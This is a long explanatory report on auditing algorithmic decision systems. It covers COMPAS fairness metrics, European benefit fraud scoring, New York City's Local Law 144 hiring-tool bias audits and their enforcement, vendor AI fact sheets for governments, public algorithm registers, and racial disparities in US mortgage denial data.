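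The remaining disagreement is about values. Someone who cares most about what a judge can infer from a score will want equal PPV, while someone who cares most about defendants who would not reoffend will want equal false positive rates. Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can lead to a gap in penalties. If every defendant with a higher-risk score faces a penalty 12 months longer than the rest, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not. More records would make that figure more precise, but a court would still have to judge whether having scores that mean the same thing in both groups justifies the extra months.

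Similarly, the choice of threshold depends on how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio ranging from 2.6 to more than 15. A court that accepts the higher figure will want to flag many more people, which will increase the number of false positives.

### Totals in the Netherlands, a formula in France

Outsiders who examined two European benefit systems had less information than ProPublica. The Dutch tax authority used software to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024) concluded that the organisations running the benefits had acted unlawfully and that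 the courts had failed to protect people.

Zaccour and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which investigated the fraud system in 2021, made a comparison by gender using only confusion matrices, without the model's inputs or any way to query the model. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) describes an analysis of every application from 2014 and 2018, which found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they may describe different stages of the work.

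Either way, totals were enough to reveal unequal treatment. The institute's statistics served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government, but they could not show what caused the inequality. Part of the cause was the use of dual nationality as a risk factor, which Dutch News reports was among the parliamentary findings.

In 2023, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net examined the fraud score used by France's family benefit agency. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the group had the model's formula but no labelled records and no way to query the live system. It rebuilt the score and ran invented claimants through it. This method can show which circumstances raise a family's score and by how much, but not how many real families of each kind the agency investigated, or how many of those had done nothing wrong.

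## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and post a summary of the results online. By contrast, the outsiders who examined COMPAS and the European benefit systems had to obtain their material case by case. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York City as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software.

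The city enacted the law in late 2021. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, held two rounds of public comment and delayed the start twice before issuing final rules in April 2023.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The department's rules define this phrase narrowly, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

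Coverage therefore depends on both what the software does and how an employer uses it. Suppose two employers rent the same CV-scoring model. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and work experience 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so the law doesn't apply. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

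The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most employers rent their tools from vendors. A city can regulate the employers in its jurisdiction, but not software companies based elsewhere.

### From applicants to impact ratios

The auditor must be independent, meaning it has no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. But the employer or the vendor hires and pays the auditor, so the auditor is not an external tester.

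If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it only scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The auditor then converts these rates into impact ratios.

The auditor calculates a ratio for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The law does not require figures for age, disability or pregnancy.

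Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978, and the city did not adopt it as a limit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although it might well be breaching other discrimination laws.

### Historical data, test data and pooling

An auditor should normally use historical data, which come from employers' real use of the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that an auditor may use "test data" if there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. The rules define test data only as data that are not historical, so auditors have a lot of choice in what they use.

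Historical data can come from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling gives small employers enough data, but it can hide what happens at any one of them. Suppose ten employers each contribute 100 men and 100 women. Each advances 50 of its men. Nine advance 50 of their women, but the tenth advances only 30. The tenth employer's own impact ratio for women is 0.6, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues note that an employer could in theory rely on a pool that contains none of its own applicants.

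The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is meant to avoid ratios based on very few people, but a percentage is a poor cutoff for that purpose. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, the auditor may omit a group of 199 people, even though that is about enough to detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. In a pool of a million, the omitted group could have almost 20,000 people. In practice, the rule mostly removed Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives from the published results.

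The employer must post the rates and ratios in the employment section of its website, along with the date it first used the tool and the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown. It can keep the full audit private. The posted figures are aggregates, so a reader can't regroup the applicants or check the totals.

Candidates must also receive a notice 10 business days before the employer uses the tool on them, according to the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Wright and colleagues say the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

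### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for these audits. The city keeps no central register, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that 31 organisations had posted by early November 2024.

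| What the team found | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports based on historical data | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |
| Reports with no identifiable type of data | 9% |
| Audits missing race or sex for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no date of first use that the team could find | 86% |
| Audits with no job role that the team could identify | 62% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
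| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

The law requires the date of first use, but 86% of audits omit it, which looks like widespread non-compliance with a simple rule. The law doesn't explicitly require job roles, but without them a reader can't tell whether an audit concerns warehouse staff or lawyers.

Some of the test data had no connection with real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. If the function draws every group's scores from the same range, about half of each group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. In another set of test data, all the groups had exactly the same selection rate.

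Pooling could also lead someone collecting evidence on tools from HireVue, a hiring software company, to count one result several times. Reports on these tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports likely drew on the same underlying analyses, but the reports did not make this clear.

Auditors interpreted even the impact ratio differently. Under the law's definition it can't exceed 1, because the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. Yet more than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. The choice of group can change the conclusion. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the lowest has a ratio of 0.67 when compared with the highest, but 0.8 when compared with the middle one.

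The meaning of "selected" also varied. Two of the tools, both from HackerRank, look for signs of cheating in coding tests, so "selected" means flagged for possible cheating. A low ratio for such a tool means that it flags the group less often than others. The team excluded these tools from its analysis of impact ratios, but a job applicant reading the table could easily mistake a low ratio for a sign that the tool disadvantages the group.

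Comparing audits over time requires dates and version numbers. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Without version numbers, the team could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected different software or different applicants. Some employers had also posted the new report at the old web address, so the previous year's results were available only to people who had saved them.

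### How much missing data can hide

Several audits were missing race or sex data for more than half of applicants. Auditors exclude these applicants from the calculation, and Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the result.

Suppose an audit knows of $n$ applicants in a group, of whom the tool selected $s$, and has another $x$ applicants whose group is unknown. If all $x$ belong to this group, its true selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected every one of them and highest when it selected every one:

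$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le \text{selection rate}\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In a hypothetical audit where the highest group's selection rate is 0.5, another group has 100 known applicants, 40 of them selected. Its reported impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. But suppose there are also 50 applicants of unknown race. If all 50 belong to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 40 out of 150, or 27%, if none of them were selected, to 90 out of 150, or 60%, if all of them were. Dividing by 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. At the top of that range, this group would have the highest rate, and the group that previously had the highest rate would have a ratio of 0.83.

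The range of possible ratios is widest for small groups. If an audit includes only two applicants known to be Native Hawaiian, one of whom advanced, the same 50 people of unknown race could put the group's ratio anywhere from about 0.04 to 1.96.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing and found that 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the missing people are spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

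The two results differ because the second method assigns far fewer missing people to each group. If the 100 known applicants in the example are a tenth of everyone whose race is known, the group gets 5 of the 50 missing people. Its impact ratio then lies between 0.76 and 0.86.

The 70% figure comes from assigning all the missing people to one group, then assigning the same people to the next. They cannot belong to both, so the figure is not the share of ratios that could all be too low at once. The 28% figure assumes that people who withhold their race have the same racial mix as people who state it. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect this information and concluded that such an assumption was unlikely to hold. Both figures measure how often an audit fails to rule out a low ratio, not how often a tool discriminates. Both include ratios that were already below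 0.8 as published.

The employer usually knows how many of the unlabelled applicants its tool selected, even if it doesn't know their race, and this number narrows the range. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50. The group's selection rate is then lowest if the group includes only the 30 rejected people (40 of 130) and highest if it includes only the 20 selected people (60 of 120). The impact ratio must lie between 0.62 and 1, compared with 0.53 to 1.2 before. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rates of unlabelled applicants, which the law does not require.

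### The four-fifths rule in practice

Impact ratios below 0.8 can be rare overall and still appear in most audits, because a full audit has 23 ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. In an earlier and smaller collection by Wright and colleagues, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio in a full audit had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 60% of full audits would contain at least one such ratio.

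Some low ratios arise by chance. Suppose a fair tool advances, on average, 10% of applicants from every group. In a group of 40, the expected number is four, and the ratio drops below 0.8 if three or fewer advance, which happens about 42% of the time. If the tool instead advances half of all applicants, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is about 8%. The four-fifths rule does not adjust for group size, and the law does not require the audit to report confidence intervals.

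All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The other 59% showed no clear trend in which groups had higher rates.

For tools that produce scores, a ratio above 0.8 can also be misleading, because the audit compares how often each group scores above the median, and few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in two groups of equal size, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation below group A's. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, so the published audit shows a ratio of 0.82, which meets the four-fifths rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants,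 6.3% of group A and 3.7% of group B get interviews, a ratio of 0.60, which is well below the rule's threshold.

Filippi and colleagues criticised the metrics in 2023, before the law took effect. According to Gerchick and colleagues, they argued that the city should have used measures that better handle differently shaped score distributions and account for employers' cutoffs. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities along the whole range of scores. That would be more useful than the median, but readers would still need to know the employer's cutoff to find the relevant figure.

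Companies have made broad claims despite these limits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no group counts. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. An auditor that depends on clients for income has a reason to avoid failing them, but clients may also have left bad results unpublished.

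Groves and colleagues interviewed firms that carry out these audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that the firms had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors cherry-pick data or comply in name only. The law does not specify what access an auditor must have, and the published reports seldom describe the access auditors had, so even a conscientious auditor may have seen only the records that a vendor chose to provide.

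### Why a missing audit proves little

In the first months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

These rates don't show how many employers break the law, though they look very low given how many use software to sort applications. If researchers find no audit for an employer, it may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or withheld a bad result to avoid a lawsuit. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside,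 so they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Groves and colleagues also studied the public comments on the draft rules and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition during rule-making. A broader definition, or a duty for every employer to declare whether it uses any such software, would have made an employer's silence easier to interpret.

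Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 gives lawyers initial evidence for one. If employers with poor results tend to withhold them, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over publishing may explain why nearly all the ratios they collected were above 0.8.

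### Enforcement

The department relies mainly on complaints. A job seeker can report that an employer used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices, but someone who received no notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, the Comptroller's report of 2 December 2025 found that the department had received only two complaints about such tools.

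Getting a complaint to the department was hard. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and DLA Piper reports that 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts many Local Law 144 audits and so has a commercial interest in how the city enforces the law.

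The department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, not the larger number that had published nothing.

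The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It had little chance of seeing such evidence, because it had received only two complaints and had reviewed only companies that had published audits. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers repeat their audits each year, and use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

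However, the department refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, so nobody knows how many were real. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller disagreed, saying that the law allows proactive investigations but the department rarely conducts them.

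Soon afterwards, in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. The early cases listed in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, and none was brought under Local Law 144.

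There are signs that this could change. A bill introduced in the City Council in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own complaint portal. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), was advising companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

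More staff will help only if they look for employers that have published nothing. Levine inherited the refusal to look for them and could reverse it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena power. The commissioner could therefore ask a sample of large employers what software they use and how much weight they give it. Even a few dozen answers would begin to show how many of the employers that published nothing are following the law.

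### The case for the law, and what lawsuits can add

The law did force measurement where there had been almost none. No law requires employers to publish how their human recruiters treat different groups, so even a flawed audit of a hiring tool tells applicants more than they can learn about those recruiters. Because employers had to post their audit results, Gerchick and colleagues could build an open dataset covering multiple vendors and years. We know that 83% of audits lack some demographic data because the law makes auditors count the people they leave out. Employers, vendors and auditors have also had to learn how to do these tests, which should make a stricter law easier to introduce.

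Wright and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers could not tell whether New York City's bias audit law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. Most of the fixes are simple: a public register, permanent copies of old audits, version numbers, actual cutoffs, and selection rates for people of unknown race or sex. The larger gap is the uncertainty about who the law covers, which these fixes would not resolve.

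Federal enforcement may not make up the difference. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued against enforcing the main employment discrimination law based on unequal outcomes alone, which impact ratios measure. Private lawsuits are another route. For example, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a hiring software supplier can itself face discrimination claims, including claims about age, which the city's audits do not cover.

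In such a case, a judge can order the company to hand over record-level data, scores, cutoffs and internal tests, none of which Local Law 144 makes public. This happens through discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. But discovery comes only after someone has sued and the case has survived early attempts to dismiss it, and courts often keep the most useful records confidential.

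## Fact sheets that vendors write for government buyers

A government buying an AI system can ask for the vendor's internal tests before it signs the contract, without having to sue for them. In the past, many agencies ended up with very little information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies themselves lacked basic facts about the algorithms they used, such as the training data and the inputs.

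Many governments now ask vendors to fill in a standard document, an idea that comes from machine learning research. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, performance and limits. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe what a dataset contains and how its creators collected it. Researchers at IBM combined similar questions in a "FactSheet" for AI services, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard.

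The GovAI Coalition adapted the FactSheet for local government. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, privacy staff at the city and staff at other agencies had found vendors reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data use. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and the coalition published its form in March 2024. More than 600 public bodies have since joined. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024), co-written by a San José employee, calls the form's technical details "AI nutrition facts".

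The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 questions, which the vendor answers in its own words. They cover what data the vendor used for training and testing, how well the system performs, what biases it has, and whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias. None of them covers how many cases the test included or what the error rates were for each group. The City of San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* also has a question, missing from the coalition's form, about whether the vendor measured performance on the same data it used for training.

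Vendors have to complete the form to join the coalition, which keeps a searchable public registry of the results. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate.

### What 39 completed sheets contained

Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers scored the answers separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, on which 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public bodies. They did not test any of the products, so the scores measure how much vendors disclosed but not whether their claims were true.

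Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its datasets "with proprietary methods". A vendor with a middle score said its permit-review tool was trained on municipal project files but didn't say which municipalities had supplied them.

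Testers could lack information they need even about a tool with a top score. The vendor of one such tool, a writing tool, said it was trained on a random, de-identified sample of text from users with free accounts. A tester would still not know which languages or dialects those users wrote in, or how well the sample represented the public employees who would use the tool.

The answers on performance were worse. The paper gives the number of sheets with no results as 21 in one place and 22 in another. Of the 21, 18 mentioned a performance measure but gave no figure for it. No sheet got the top score, which requires the vendor to explain its method as well as its results. Vendors that reported figures usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset.

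Some vendors answered with marketing figures. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which may well matter to a buyer but doesn't measure whether the reports are correct.

### Checking a claim of 90% accuracy

One sheet claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". For a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services, for example, the vendor would need to add several details before anyone could interpret the figure, let alone check it.

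| Missing detail | What the 90% could mean |
|---|---|
| Number of questions | If the chatbot got 45 of 50 right, the 95% interval is about 79% to 96%. If it got 4,500 of 5,000 right, the interval is 89% to 91%. |
| Unanswered questions | If the chatbot declined to answer a fifth of the questions and the vendor left them out, it answered only 72% of all questions correctly. |
| Results by group | If one question in eight was in Spanish, the chatbot could have got 95% right in English and 55% in Spanish. |
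| Source of the questions | If the vendor tested on questions from the training data, accuracy on new ones is probably lower. |
| Version and date | If the vendor has since changed the underlying model, the figure describes a product that is no longer on sale. |

The vendor would also have to say who judged the answers and what counted as correct. The mix of questions matters as much as their number. If half of a district's questions were in Spanish, for example, the chatbot in the third row would be right only 75% of the time.

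For other products, even a well-documented accuracy figure can be useless. If 10% of permit applications break a rule, a tool that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

A city could fill many of these gaps itself. It could take 300 real questions from its call centre, have staff agree on the right answers, and put the questions to the chatbot during a trial. If the chatbot's true accuracy is 90%, the city's estimate should usually fall within about 3.4 percentage points of it. To compare languages, the city would need enough questions in each. The vendor would only need to provide black-box access.

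### Why vendors withhold information

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they wrote to a government could become public under open-records laws and reach their competitors. One said the company would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal departments were especially wary. Vendors were also unsure how readers would interpret a detailed answer, and saw little reward for giving one.

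Many vendors also lack the information because they build their products on a large model from another company, such as GPT-4, and know only what that company publishes about its training data. Several interviewees suggested that the form let vendors pick the underlying model from a standard list.

These reasons explain the poor answers about training data better than they explain the poor answers about performance. A vendor that built its product on someone else's model can still test the product. Publishing the number of test cases and the error rate for each group would reveal very little to a competitor about the design. More likely, vendors leave these figures out because a poor result would hurt sales, or because they have never run a proper test.

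Vendors have a further reason to be selective because the registry is also a marketplace. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and others promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offered "tireless" support. Some buyers encouraged this approach. A city finance specialist said the office wanted to know only how the product would solve its problem, not the technical details. Other buyers wanted to know about training data and bias, but vendors and agencies acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers.

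Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask who the reviewers are, how many cases each one reviews per hour, and how often they overrule the system. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer as a "gotcha".

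This is sensible advice for a buyer, but the evidence for it comes from interviews, and the study did not measure whether follow-up questions led to better disclosure. Most interviewees were active in the coalition, which worked closely with the researchers, so vendors outside it may be less forthcoming. A private conversation also does not help an external tester, who sees only the published sheet. The researchers recommend adding independent audits, trials and system tests, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

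### Would "comply or explain" help?

Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, propose that companies publish regular fairness reports, much as many now report on their environmental impact. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company must either make a disclosure or publish its reasons for not making it. The reports would cover four things:

- every use the company makes of machine learning models
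- the fairness measures it chose, its reasons, and what it gave up by choosing them
- any methods it used to reduce bias
- the training data or, if the company withholds the data, a published audit of them by a third party

Companies would also report accuracy separately for each demographic group. They would have to provide the detailed reports only for models whose predictions or decisions directly affect individuals.

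One of the article's case studies suggests how fact sheets could help. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after a false match by face recognition software from DataWorks Plus. The company had marketed its matches as "accurate and reliable". Its general manager later told the New York Times that the company's checks on the systems it bought from subcontractors were not "scientific" and that it had not formally measured their accuracy or bias. A requirement to report error rates by race would have forced the company to test the software or publicly admit that it hadn't.

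The same rule would require vendors to explain the missing results in each of the 21 fact sheets that lack them. But vendors can already cite reasons such as trade secrets or a supplier that holds the data, and someone has to be willing to reject bad explanations. Yap and Lim rely largely on investors, customers and the public to do this, backed by rewards for whistleblowers and penalties for companies that fail to explain deliberate omissions. Investors may be able to pressure a large bank. But eight of the nine vendor employees in the FactSheet study worked at companies with 50 or fewer people, few of which are likely to have public shareholders. Customers have the leverage over these companies, and a city would have to use it by refusing to buy without test results.

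Letting companies choose their own fairness measure is also risky. Chouldechova showed that a score usually can't satisfy every measure at once, so a company can pick one that makes its product look good. The company would have to explain its choice, but a reader would learn more from a table of right and wrong predictions for each group.

The proposed audit of training data would not fill this gap. An auditor might find that a dataset contains few older women, but would still have to test the finished product to learn how it treats them. The company would presumably pay for the audit too.

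The article's other case study concerns the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator analysed the bank's records for nearly 400,000 applicants and found no violation of fair lending law. Spouses who shared their finances could still differ in ways that affected their credit, for example if only one of them was named on the mortgage. Yap and Lim argue that publishing a list of the factors in the model would have prevented some of the misunderstanding. That seems right, but a list could not have shown whether the bank treated women fairly, which the regulator needed record-level data to investigate.

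Legally requiring vendors to answer may not, on its own, improve their answers either. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Kuehnert and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a requirement encourages or discourages candour. New York City's hiring law led some employers to publish impact ratios, probably because it specified that figure, but it left employers to decide whether the law applied to them.

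### Registers that depend on agencies to report

A fact sheet or fairness report is useful only if people know the system exists. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) describes New York as one of the few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use. The city's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report each year on tools that analyse data with AI or similar methods, help make decisions, and materially affect the public.

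The latest register is the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), which covers 2025. It lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 55 tools at 13 agencies a year earlier. Another 39 agencies took part and reported none. Agencies may be using more tools or reporting more of the ones they already had, and the totals alone don't show which.

Each agency decides what to report. At a council hearing in October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about a Department of Buildings tool for finding façade defects, which was mentioned in the state comptroller's 2023 audit but not in the register. Alex Foard of the technology office replied that his office offers guidance and asks agencies to certify that they have complied, "and so we accept that certification" (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy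 of reports*, 2024). The department reported no tools for 2025 either, and the register gives no reason, though there may be a good one.

The comptroller published a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, and still had no finished procedures for approving AI tools, ensuring data quality, or monitoring accuracy and bias. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the comptroller also found that the city had no complete inventory of its tools and no formal process for public concerns about them. Some risk assessments were voluntary. The city responded by citing the record number of tools in its register, which does not answer the criticism that the register is incomplete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June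 2026, is meant to assess the tools and handle complaints. When the article appeared, the city had announced little about the office beyond a budget for six posts.

New York State's first inventory appears to have larger gaps. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had reported any programs, 19 in total. The motor vehicles department listed tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the face recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Agencies can ask the state to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons, and the state has not said how many it withheld.

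Even a complete register might not help a tester. The city's entry for a child-welfare model is more detailed than most of the vendors' fact sheets. The model ranks open investigations by the risk of severe harm to a child, so that a quality team can review about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 cases each year. According to the entry, the agency trained the model on 815,284 observations and tested it on another 205,241, but the entry does not give the test result. A tester would want to know what share of the children who later suffered severe harm were in the cases the model ranked highest, and whether that share differed by race.

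For two of its other models, the agency says that no family appears in both the training and test data, but it does not say this in the entry for the severe-harm model. If the same families appear in both, the test results may overstate how well the model works on families outside the training data.

An auditor could find some unreported tools by comparing a register with government contracts. Zou used state contract records to identify the State Police as a user of Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, although the force does not appear in the inventory. Checking contracts would miss tools that agencies build themselves, such as the child-welfare model, for which the city lists no vendor.

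## Mortgage records that include race and the lending decision

US mortgage lenders disclose far more than the vendors and agencies in the last section. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), they report the applications they receive to the federal government each year. The government publishes a record for each application, including the applicant's race and the lender's decision.

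The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, maintains the file. The 2019 edition covers more than 17 million applications to over 5,500 banks, credit unions and mortgage companies, according to *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), the methods paper for an investigation by the newsroom The Markup. Small lenders do not have to report, and some that do may leave out the newer fields.

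| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Public | Lender; applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, age and income; loan amount, type and purpose; property value and census tract; debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios; which scoring model and underwriting software the lender used; outcome; up to four reasons for a denial |
| Reported but withheld | Credit score; property address; dates of application and decision; the underwriting software's recommendation |
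| Not reported | Applicant's name; credit history; whether the borrower later repaid |

The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments, and the loan-to-value ratio is the share of the property's price that the loan covers. Both became public in 2019, after Congress expanded the reporting rules in response to the 2008 housing crisis. Lenders had long dismissed studies of racial gaps because the data lacked these two ratios and the credit score. The CFPB still withholds the score because it could help someone identify the applicant.

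### The gap in the public data

Martinez tested whether the two new ratios explained the gap. The analysis covered 2,433,071 applications that ended in a loan or a denial, all for conventional mortgages (those without government insurance) to buy a home to live in. It excluded withdrawn applications. Martinez then used a logistic regression to compare applicants of different races while holding 16 other factors constant, including income, loan amount and both ratios.

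The ratios did not explain the gap. Martinez reported that Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

These figures are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. The odds of denial are the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval. If lenders deny 5% of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies that they deny 8.7% of similar Black applicants, or 1.7 times the rate. The difference between the two measures is greater when the odds ratio is large. Martinez also reported that applicants who spend at least half their income on debt were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy debt-to-income ratios. If lenders deny 5% of the healthy group, the applicants with high debt are actually about 14 times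 as likely to be denied.

Even with 17 million records, 709 of the 959 local areas had too few applications to give a meaningful result. Martinez tested the 72 lenders with at least 5,000 relevant applications and got statistically significant results for 26. Seven of these had odds ratios of 2 or more for Black or Latino applicants, and The Markup named them.

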